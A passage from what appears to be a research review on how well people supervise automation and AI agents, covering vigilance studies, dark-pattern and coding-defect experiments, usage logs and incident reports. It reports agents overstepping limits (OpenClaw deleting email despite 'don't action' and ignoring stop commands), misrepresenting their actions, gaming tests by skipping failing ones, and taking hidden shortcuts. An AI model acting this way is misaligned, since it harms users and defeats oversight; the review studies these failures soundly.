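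Real workplaces sometimes write down what people must check, so we can tell whether someone checked too little without a model of ideal attention. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit because its flaps and slats weren't extended, killing 154 people. Investigators found that the crew hadn't used the taxi checklist, which would have made them confirm the setting, and that a warning system meant to catch the mistake wasn't working. Prinzel counts this as an example of complacent reliance on automation. People can argue about what the crew were thinking, but they skipped a check that the checklist required.

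Complacency may also depend on the person. In Prinzel's own experiment, people who were more confident in their ability to monitor had less potential for complacency, but that confidence also limited how they used automation to manage their workload and increased other risky states of mind. These mixed effects would be hard to turn into advice for users.

### How much the machine takes over

Earlier experiments, including those of Kessel and Wickens in 1982, compared people who used automation with people who didn't. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether the amount of work the machine does also matters. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make decisions, and then made the system fail. People took longer to make decisions after the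 failure, and the delay was associated with lower "situation awareness", which means knowing what is going on and what it implies.

That loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. They reasoned that people who only review a decision take in the situation less thoroughly than people who have to make it. Their participants had no second task, so complacency in the sense of divided attention can't be the whole explanation. The out-of-the-loop problem may therefore affect even a user who watches every step of the train booking.

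A single experiment shows little about how general this is. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it took over a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

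| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average agreement with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it stopped. The figures don't show how much worse, because the method records only whether one condition did significantly better than another. A slight delay would count the same as a complete failure to cope. Results also varied between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

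In the experiments that crossed from machines presenting information to machines choosing what to do, the average agreement for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A computer-using agent is well past that point, since it chooses nearly every action and also carries it out. But only two of the six experiments in that group appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so −0.90 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of action selection, though it is a reason to examine that effect more closely.

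Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such results can be used to predict performance there at all. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on their parts. They would rather study the complex setting itself and base design principles on what they observe. Their criticism seems fair if someone bases a design rule for a power station on an experiment with students. It does less to weaken the modest conclusion that people can lose some understanding when they give up decisions.

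The meta-analysis also did not measure noticing, because in its breakdown condition the automation stopped completely and the person had to do the task by hand. An agent that freezes on the payment page creates the same situation, and the user can hardly overlook it. But if the agent buys insurance without mentioning it and keeps working, the user has to discover the problem before taking over.

### What carries over to computer-using agents

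Results from monitoring experiments are hard to generalize from one setting to another. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared classic vigilance tasks with experiments on drivers and found little overlap. They also found major differences between the instructions and conditions used in simulators and those used on real roads. Generalizing from driving to using a web browser must be at least as uncertain as generalizing from Mackworth's clock to driving. The experiments are better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how often they occur.

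The experiments most resemble the use of an agent in that people have other work to do. Someone who has handed over a train booking will probably answer email in the meantime, much as participants in the 1993 experiment flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel. The agent may be harder to monitor because its window may be behind another one or on a remote computer, whereas the participants had everything on one screen. But the user can usually leave the email for a minute, while the simulated aircraft would have drifted off course.

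Still, people don't always turn to other things when a machine takes over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether drivers look away from the road more when automation is on. But drivers have strong reasons to keep looking, while people who use an agent have often delegated the task so they can do something else.

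How long someone has been monitoring matters mainly for long jobs. In the driving follow-up, most of the decline came within 20 minutes, which would be halfway through a 40-minute desktop job. Laboratory studies are much less useful for understanding complacency that builds up over months of successful bookings, since the 1993 participants took part for only two hours in total.

Users can also often go back and look, which laboratory participants mostly couldn't do. A participant whose mind wandered while a vehicle was visible for a third of a second had no second chance to see it. A user can reread a confirmation email or, if the agent keeps screenshots, examine the payment page the next morning when rested. The vigilance experiments are therefore much weaker evidence about faults that people can discover and undo later.

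Reviewing the agent's log afterwards is of limited help. By the next morning, it may be too late to undo a mistake, such as a ticked insurance box for a policy that can't be cancelled, a non-refundable fare or a sent message. The user is also searching for something rare. Someone looking for one problem in 200 screenshots is in much the same position as Wolfe's searchers when tools were scarce, who missed nearly a third of the tools even though they could choose how long to look.

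Perhaps the biggest difference between these experiments and checking an agent's work is the kind of fault people have to notice. In every experiment described here that measured detection, participants were told what to look for: a double step, a tool, a vehicle sticking out into the lane, or a malfunction on a gauge. With an agent, whether something is a fault, such as a ticked box, usually depends on what the user wanted.

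Supervising an agent could be easier or harder than monitoring automation in the laboratory, depending on the error. Laboratory miss rates are probably too high for errors that contradict the request, such as a ticket for the wrong day, because the mistake is still there when the user looks again. They are probably too low for errors the request didn't mention, such as added insurance, because participants missed some targets even when they knew exactly what to look for, and the user isn't looking for insurance.

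Failures were also much more common in the laboratory than some agent failures will be. Experimenters need enough failures to measure, so even the more reliable routine in the 1993 study missed one malfunction in eight. An agent that makes one bad click in 200 gives its user far less practice at spotting mistakes, and the low-prevalence effect suggests the user will catch a smaller share of them. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single automation failure is a better model for such an agent than the longer experiments.

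The finding about changing reliability is harder to apply to agents. Agents perform unevenly across tasks, and a user who sees one do well on bookings and badly on spreadsheets might stay alert, as the third group did in 1993. But those participants were watching gauges that showed the malfunctions the automation missed. If most of an agent's mistakes are silent defects, an unreliable agent can look consistent to its user.

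Finally, the user of a computer-using agent is not a trained operator. Most laboratory participants were students, but the experimenters taught them the task and told them that catching failures was their job. The drivers in the follow-up also had a four-minute practice run with feedback on every hit, miss and false alarm. An airline crew has years of training and a checklist. Someone who types "two tickets to Edinburgh on Friday" has had no practice at catching an agent's mistakes, gets feedback only on the ones that come to light, and may not think of themselves as supervising anything.

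## Experiments with people supervising present-day AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which people supervise AI agents that shop, sign up for subscriptions and write software. There are still few of these experiments, and most have between 20 and 60 participants. Only one had the same people both do tasks by hand and supervise a computer-using agent, which is the comparison needed to tell whether supervising makes people notice less.

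### The same pages, alone and as a supervisor

That experiment is the second half of *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues. In the first half, agents worked alone on mock shopping, video and social media sites that the researchers had built, each with one of 16 manipulative designs. The researchers then recruited 22 people to use the same sites. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants used made-up personal details and could skip a task if they got stuck or didn't want to continue.

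The agent was OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, which had done best of the six agents in the first half. To avoid long waits, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its screen in another. They could pause the recording. The researchers counted letting it run as approval and skipping the rest as an objection.

Participants avoided more of the manipulations when they supervised. The table lists seven of the 16 manipulations and how Operator handled each one by itself in the first half.

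| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided as supervisor | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent to personalised advertising | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| The same consent box with confusing wording (a trick question) | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Extra item slipped into the shopping cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
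| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Sign-up form that blocks the page | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Product labelled "300+ bought in past month" | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |

Supervision improved results in ten of the 16 tasks, according to Tang and colleagues' figures, although they write that it helped in 14. Four tasks were at 100% in both conditions, and two got worse. The average over all 16 rose from 72% to about 85%.

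Each percentage covers only 10 to 12 people. The figures for the pre-ticked box represent 4 of 12 people working alone and 8 of 10 supervising. Those for the trick question represent 5 of 11 and 9 of 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern of ten improvements and two declines is harder to attribute to chance, although all twelve results come from the same 22 people.

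A bigger problem is that the agent may have caused much of the improvement. Working alone in the first half, Operator got past 11 of the manipulations and stopped to consult the user about the other five. If the recordings resembled those runs, supervisors had few mistakes to catch. On the 11 manipulations that Operator could handle, participants' success rate rose from 90% alone to 98% as supervisors, when they had to do little more than let the agent continue. On the other five, it rose from 33% to 54%, and the agent's question may have alerted them to the problem.

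The pre-ticked consent box is the closest thing in the experiment to the insurance box in the train booking. The rise from 33% to 80% probably reflects how people respond when an agent stops at such a box, but the train-booking agent left the box ticked and paid.

Many agents are also easier to manipulate than Operator was. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* tested agents on 700 tasks and found that manipulative designs steered them to a bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. In the experiment with Operator, people working alone failed to avoid a similar share, 28%. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. If an agent falls for 70% of manipulations, its supervisor would have to catch about 56% of those failures to match a person working alone.

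### Avoiding a trap without seeing it

After every task, participants read a short definition of deceptive design and said whether they had just seen anything like it. Every page contained some, but they answered "no" after 59% of the tasks they did alone and 66% of the tasks they supervised. When supervising, participants avoided more manipulations but reported noticing them less often.

Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something they didn't expect, which could explain both of these seemingly contradictory results. Suppose a subscription's terms include a clause about selling personal data, and the agent accepts the terms without scrolling through them. The supervisor dislikes that and skips the rest of the recording. The researchers count this as avoiding the manipulation because the subscription never went through, but the supervisor never read the clause and so truthfully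 reports seeing nothing deceptive. In three of the 16 designs, including this one, supervisors could avoid the manipulation only by skipping the task.

The agent sometimes avoided a manipulative design that the supervisor hadn't noticed. In coding their interviews, Tang and colleagues found 17 instances in which a supervised task ended well even though the participant had missed the design because of the pace of the recording or the limited view of the screen. For tasks that people did alone, the list of reasons for success includes 22 instances in which participants recognised that the site was designed to deceive them. The list for supervised tasks has no such entry.

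In signal-detection terms, someone who stops at any surprise has a low criterion, and so will also interrupt many harmless actions. This experiment couldn't measure how many, because it had no pages without a manipulation on which to count false alarms. Supervisors may therefore have been more willing to object without being better at telling good actions from bad. They also lost nothing by skipping a mock subscription, whereas someone who stops a real train booking still has no tickets, and might let a small surprise pass for that reason.

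The difference in noticing is weaker evidence than the difference in avoidance. The two conditions had 176 answers each and differed by about 12, which is small enough to be chance. Asking the question must also have affected the answers. Tang and colleagues hadn't told participants that the study was about manipulation, but anyone who had answered the question once could guess. Both percentages therefore probably overstate how much an ordinary user would notice.

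Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, and so overlooked sales pressure attached to other products. That does no harm if nobody buys those products, but the participants also learned less about what was available. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site, thought the bags looked rather small, and said they wouldn't have chosen them. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Shneiderman worried about this kind of loss in 1997. The avoidance rates don't measure it, because an agent can avoid every manipulation on a page and still buy a product the user wouldn't have chosen.

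The supervisors spent some of their attention on the agent instead of the page. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices; one assumed, without being sure, that it had bought the cheapest product. Eight said they often missed actions while switching back and forth between the plan and the screen.

When people supervised an agent, they avoided the manipulations more often but said they had noticed something in a smaller share of tasks. These two results are easy to confuse. Tran, in *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a Northeastern University news story about the experiment, reports that people fell for the manipulations "even more often" when they supervised, which the avoidance rates contradict.

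The experiment addresses whether supervisors notice less than people doing the task, but only for supervisors who have nothing else to do. This is a favourable condition, since people in the flight-simulation experiments of 1993 monitored automation well when that was their only job. Someone who answers email while the agent shops would probably do worse. On the other hand, participants watched a recording, so they couldn't take over or tell the agent to choose a different product. A live agent would have given them more ways to respond when they doubted what it was doing. Eight short tasks are also far too few to show whether noticing declines with experience.

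### Finished work with a hidden fault

Many users will look only at the finished result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch mistakes at that point, using an agent that writes computer programs. A coding agent edits files instead of clicking through web pages, but its user also describes what they want and then has to decide whether to accept the result.

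The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 and could program in Python at a basic level or better. Each did six tasks, and the agent wrote a short function for each task. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code was wrong and failed a set of automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes before handing in the work.

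One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. In the silent-defect version, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example without seeing anything wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member would have given a balance that wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They handed in the other 43 programs with the defect still there, and for 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it, so asking users whether they are sure would do little to distinguish correct programs from defective ones.

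Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would work somewhat better. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves high didn't check more than people who rated themselves low, so a rating is informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating.

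Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer would have helped in the other tasks. They weren't typing for 62% of the time in successful tasks and 43% in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, but neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones.

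These results complicate the idea that supervisors should do fairly well when a result contradicts the request. The silent defects broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case, and they stayed on the screen, unlike a hazard that passes quickly in a driving simulator. People still missed most of them, perhaps because the defects were hard to check against the request. Someone who asked for a Friday ticket can see at a glance that one marked "Saturday" is wrong. If a program ignores refunds when its instructions say to handle them, a supervisor may not notice until they think to try a refund. Agents' work in spreadsheets and accounts probably contains many mistakes like the refund one.

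The overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants caught the missing refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program merged two classes when one started exactly as the other ended. With a different set of six defects, the overall rate could have been 20% or 60%.

The experiment also had no group who wrote the functions by hand. Someone writing the timetable program themselves could easily have made the same mistake about back-to-back classes and then overlooked it. So the 61% miss rate can't establish that delegation made people worse at noticing mistakes, but it does show that people who know they are responsible for a result and have time to check it can miss most of its hidden faults while feeling confident in it.

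### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues went through the recordings of all 71 silent-defect tasks to find where each one had gone wrong.

| How far the participant got | Tasks that reached this point | Why some went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the compulsory automatic checks | 71 | In 6, the participant did no other checking |
| Checked in some further way | 65 | In 23, the checking was only general, such as rerunning the supplied example |
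| Checked something specific to the task | 40 | In 5, the participant tested for a different fault |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant didn't recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 4, the participant didn't manage to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

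Few of the failures happened because participants didn't check. They did something beyond the compulsory checks in 92% of the tasks. The largest share of failures came from checking without any particular fault in mind. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the unusual cases. Another had the agent write tests, then ran them. Neither had necessarily worked out what might be wrong. By contrast, one participant realised that the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, tried a mixture, and found that the program failed.

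A user who checks an agent's work without a particular fault in mind can spend ten minutes on it and learn nothing, though they may feel they have been careful. Bainbridge described a similar problem among plant operators who filled in logs without noticing the numbers.

In five tasks, participants ran an example that produced the wrong output, but they didn't recognise the error and carried on. More information wouldn't obviously have helped them, because they lacked a clear idea of what the right output should look like.

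Programming knowledge helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's concern that supervisors rely on skills they acquired by doing the work, and they don't support the hope that people will become good supervisors simply by using agents a lot. People also miss mistakes outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people working with a computer-using agent got one task wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

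### After a failure, and after a success

If success makes people careless, a visible failure should make them careful again, at least for a while. The order of the tasks in the coding experiment allowed a rough test of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, compared with 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between.

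The difference is striking, but the 11 tasks came from just six people. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but one more success among the 11 would raise that to about 14%. There may be one more, because the two groups add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35, or 37%, whereas the paper gives 40% for all silent defects that came after a visible failure, which implies 14 of 35. That overall figure is also almost identical to the 39% for silent defects that came before a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

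A larger change in the opposite direction came after the first three tasks, when participants saw how their solutions had actually turned out. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before then, and they fixed 18 of 35 afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they checked better. They tested something specific in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. One participant, surprised at having failed a task that had seemed to go well, suspected a trap and looked harder.

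People became better at noticing the agent's mistakes over the course of a session. Practice may account for part of this, since the two halves always came in the same order. The results sheet may account for more of it, and everyday users rarely get a list of what they missed. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which probably made participants wary. They never had a long run of good results, so the experiment can't show whether noticing declines during one.

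The limited evidence for such a decline comes from people's own accounts. Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several recalled noticing their lapse only when something went visibly wrong. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. But in interviews like these, people can only report the lapses they eventually found out about.

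### What people say they would check

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked people how much they intended to check an AI's work. They showed 56 students in Milan seven short videos of everyday activities. For each video, the students answered a question about the order of events, looked at an answer presented as the AI's, and rated their trust in the system. They then chose whether, if they had to summarise a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

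The students chose to use the AI and check its work in 230 of the 392 trials (58.7%), rejected its help in 114, and delegated fully in only 48. Even when they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they kept some control in 172 of 217 trials. They evidently didn't see trusting a system as a reason to stop checking it.

The 58.7% figure reflects what students said they would do in an imaginary future task, not how often they actually checked. Choosing to verify took none of their time, and "checking" could mean anything from glancing at one scene to reworking the whole answer. In the coding experiment, participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 tasks, and that was enough to fix 28 defects. Many supervisors probably intend to check, but their intentions are weak evidence of how many mistakes they will notice.

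In the Milan study, the odds that a student would choose a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each successive video, so they were a little over three times as high at the seventh video as at the first. Trust ratings showed no such trend. The true increase per video could be anywhere from 2% to 45%, and it might reflect tiredness or growing familiarity with the task. If the increase is real, people may become more willing to hand over work without coming to believe that the system is more reliable, and a survey of trust would not detect the change.

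Twenty-eight of the students also saw the AI's answer as an editable diagram of the people, objects and events in the video. All of them used the diagram, and 16 changed or deleted something in it. The students with the diagram were more willing to delegate than those who saw only text, but Chiatti and colleagues found no reliable sign that their willingness matched their trust any better. The groups were small and uneven, so this is only a reason not to assume that people who have more to inspect will supervise better.

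Participants in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave a less reassuring forecast of their own behaviour. The 20 participants, all employees of a large technology company, typed requests to what they thought was a web agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. Each participant gave the "agent" six tasks, either booking a holiday home or shopping online. In one task it chose an option that differed from the instruction, and in another it got stuck in a loop.

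Many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many noticed the wrong option. Participants generally agreed that they wouldn't watch an agent closely in real life, because using it would then save hardly any time. Several added that errors could easily go unnoticed if the user wasn't paying full attention. One said that an interrupt button was "definitely not enough" unless the user was staring at the screen the whole time.

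This is another reason to think that experiments overstate how much supervisors notice. In both this experiment and the one with Operator, people watched because that was what they were there to do. The participants expected to behave differently at home, although they said they would want more involvement when money was at stake, a step was irreversible, or they didn't know the website. One said they would even want to follow a low-risk job like registering a bus card step by step, because they had never done it.

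One participant also said that watching an agent scroll through a list of rentals would reveal that it had looked at only six of them. A report might not mention this, and a user who reads "I found the best rental for your dates" has no reason to ask how many the agent considered.

### Better results with less understanding

Supervisors who understand less may still end up with better work, as in the earlier example of the unwanted insurance policies. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared two degrees of delegation in programming. They gave 20 students 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code for the user to apply, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. All the students were regular Copilot users and none had used a coding agent before.

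Participants completed 25% of their tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. For the tasks they got right, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot, and 12.5 minutes looking at the agent's work and writing to it. Including the agent's own working time, the average with the agent was 27.9 minutes, so it saved them effort but didn't make the tasks faster.

However, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the students' long familiarity with Copilot could explain some of it. Their comments suggest that it also helped to have to run Copilot's code themselves and deal with whatever broke. One student said that the bad code and the errors were what made the changes understandable. The agent dealt with most of the errors out of sight, and one student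 had to ask it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so why.

The overall pattern resembles what Onnasch and colleagues found across earlier automation experiments, in which people performed better but had a weaker grasp of the situation. The students' supervision presumably contributed something to the 60%, because Chen and colleagues had picked tasks that agents of the time didn't solve by themselves.

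It is harder to say whether the students noticed enough of the agent's mistakes. The researchers planted no faults and had nobody work without AI, so they could count finished tasks but not caught mistakes. With the agent, 40% of the tasks still ended without a correct solution. The completion rate is the same whether a student knows the program doesn't work, and so can keep trying or ask for help, or wrongly believes it works and hands it in. The coding experiment with silent defects suggests that many of those who hand in faulty work will feel sure it is correct.

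## Records and reports from everyday use

When people use an agent for their own tasks, they choose how closely to watch it, and session logs, interviews and complaints show some of these choices. Unlike the experiments, these records cover people's habits over months of use and include some real losses. But because researchers didn't plant the mistakes, they don't know how many there were to notice.

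### Stepping in on the open web

The closest match to the train booking is CowCorpus, a collection of 400 recorded web tasks. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) built it by recording 20 people as they used an agent called CowPilot. Each person did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choosing. One assigned task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Users could pause the agent, take over for a few steps and hand control back.

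On the tasks they had chosen, people took about 16 steps for every 100 the agent took, compared with 22 on the set tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because their own tasks were shorter and 58% of them were searches for information, where a mistake usually does little harm. How much people did overall is less certain. The dataset has just over 4,200 steps, 1,476 of them by people, but Guo and colleagues' per-task averages imply that people took only about 500.

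Users stepped in to correct errors, get past obstacles the agent couldn't handle, such as captchas, and change choices they didn't like. Often they hadn't specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. As with the fares page in the train booking, a user who wasn't watching might never have thought about the choice and would have received a brand they didn't want.

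Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four styles:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in at all.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and then tended to finish the job themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and traded control back and forth with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for short corrections, and consistently handed control back.

The researchers set their clustering program to find four groups among 20 people, so the number of groups is partly their choice. The hands-off users are also hard to interpret, because someone who never steps in may have missed every mistake or had none to correct, and a log of interventions looks the same in both cases.

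### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week. They focused on setting limits and agreeing on a plan with the agent before a run, and on reviewing the result afterwards. Hardly any watched the agent at work. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. They could work this way partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so their habits may not suit a 40-minute job.

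The developers took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and many skimmed its explanations for anything odd. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, though the code with silent defects in the earlier coding experiment had passed its tests too.

Another shortcut was to trust the agent with unfamiliar work. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit." Reading every line reveals little to someone who doesn't know what a mistake would look like, which fits Bainbridge's concern about operators without manual experience.

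Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because the developers checked more carefully when mistakes would matter more. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But the interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, because the developers could describe only the faults they had found.

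Several of them did find the agent's code slow to review because they hadn't written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had changed something else. Writing the code by hand would have given them much of the understanding they needed to review it.

An agent can get an acceptable answer by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and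 the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had reached the answer. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, so these three sources aren't fully independent.

A second task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the labels on a plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. But the plot can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame. This happens when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, without adjusting for the difference.

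These scientists were evaluating agents, so they had a reason to study the records of each run. A biologist who only wanted the average speeds would have had acceptable numbers and no reason to look further, even though the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with the next batch of flies.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it more often than newer users did. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users. These records come close to testing whether success makes supervisors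 careless. If it did, experienced users should object less than new ones.

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve each action can object by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, interrupting becomes their main way to object. This change would raise both figures even if users noticed the same number of mistakes as before.

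Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asks for approval by default, so new users may approve actions one by one only because they haven't changed the setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Not all the interruptions were responses to mistakes, either. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and reacting to an agent that was slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. Even if every interruption had caught a mistake, interrupting 9% of turns would be excellent with mistakes in 10% of turns, but poor with mistakes in 40%. The figures are good evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but we can't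 tell from them whether those users catch a larger or smaller share of mistakes.

Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes fewer mistakes the more likely reason for the drop, but staff would also have intervened less if they were paying less attention.

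Records from software work may also make supervisors look better at catching an agent's mistakes than they would be in other tasks. Anthropic points out that people can test code, compare versions and review it before release. Someone who asks an agent to buy a non-refundable ticket can do none of this after the agent has paid.

### Noticing without being able to stop it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting her email anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts on his blog and describes her screenshot.

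At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW." The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

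Yue noticed the deletions while they were still under way, though it isn't clear how long they had been going on by 6:00. In signal-detection terms this was a hit, but noticing made no difference for at least three minutes. Preventing a loss therefore depends on the user's controls as well as their attention, and an experiment that measured only whether Yue had spotted the problem would have counted her supervision as a success.

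Yue had some reason to trust the agent, because it had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, unlike the test one, was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and Yue explained that it lost her original instruction in the process.

People can also notice a mistake too late, even when the controls work. In a controlled study, *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. Students expressed regret when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result as successful. They trusted it least on the email task, where it sent a message they couldn't take back.

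### Failures that nobody reports

Yue's story became public because the agent's mistake was obvious. If it had deleted three old emails and reported that the inbox was tidy, there would probably have been no post. Even this famous case took almost four months to reach the AI Incident Database, where its entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), dates from June.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, gathered a much larger set of complaints. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for those in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. The search found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which the researchers divided into 23 categories and seven groups.

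| What the user complained of | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wasted time or money, or stopped too early | 29.0% | Running long after progress had ceased |
| It didn't follow instructions or the plan | 26.8% | Doing something other than the approved plan |
| It misrepresented its actions, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | Reporting an update to a file it hadn't changed |
| It misjudged its authority | 15.7% | Rewriting a text when asked only for advice |
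| It behaved badly in conversation | 6.8% | Agreeing with the user against the evidence |
| It exposed information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| It met the target but missed the purpose | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests to make them "pass" |

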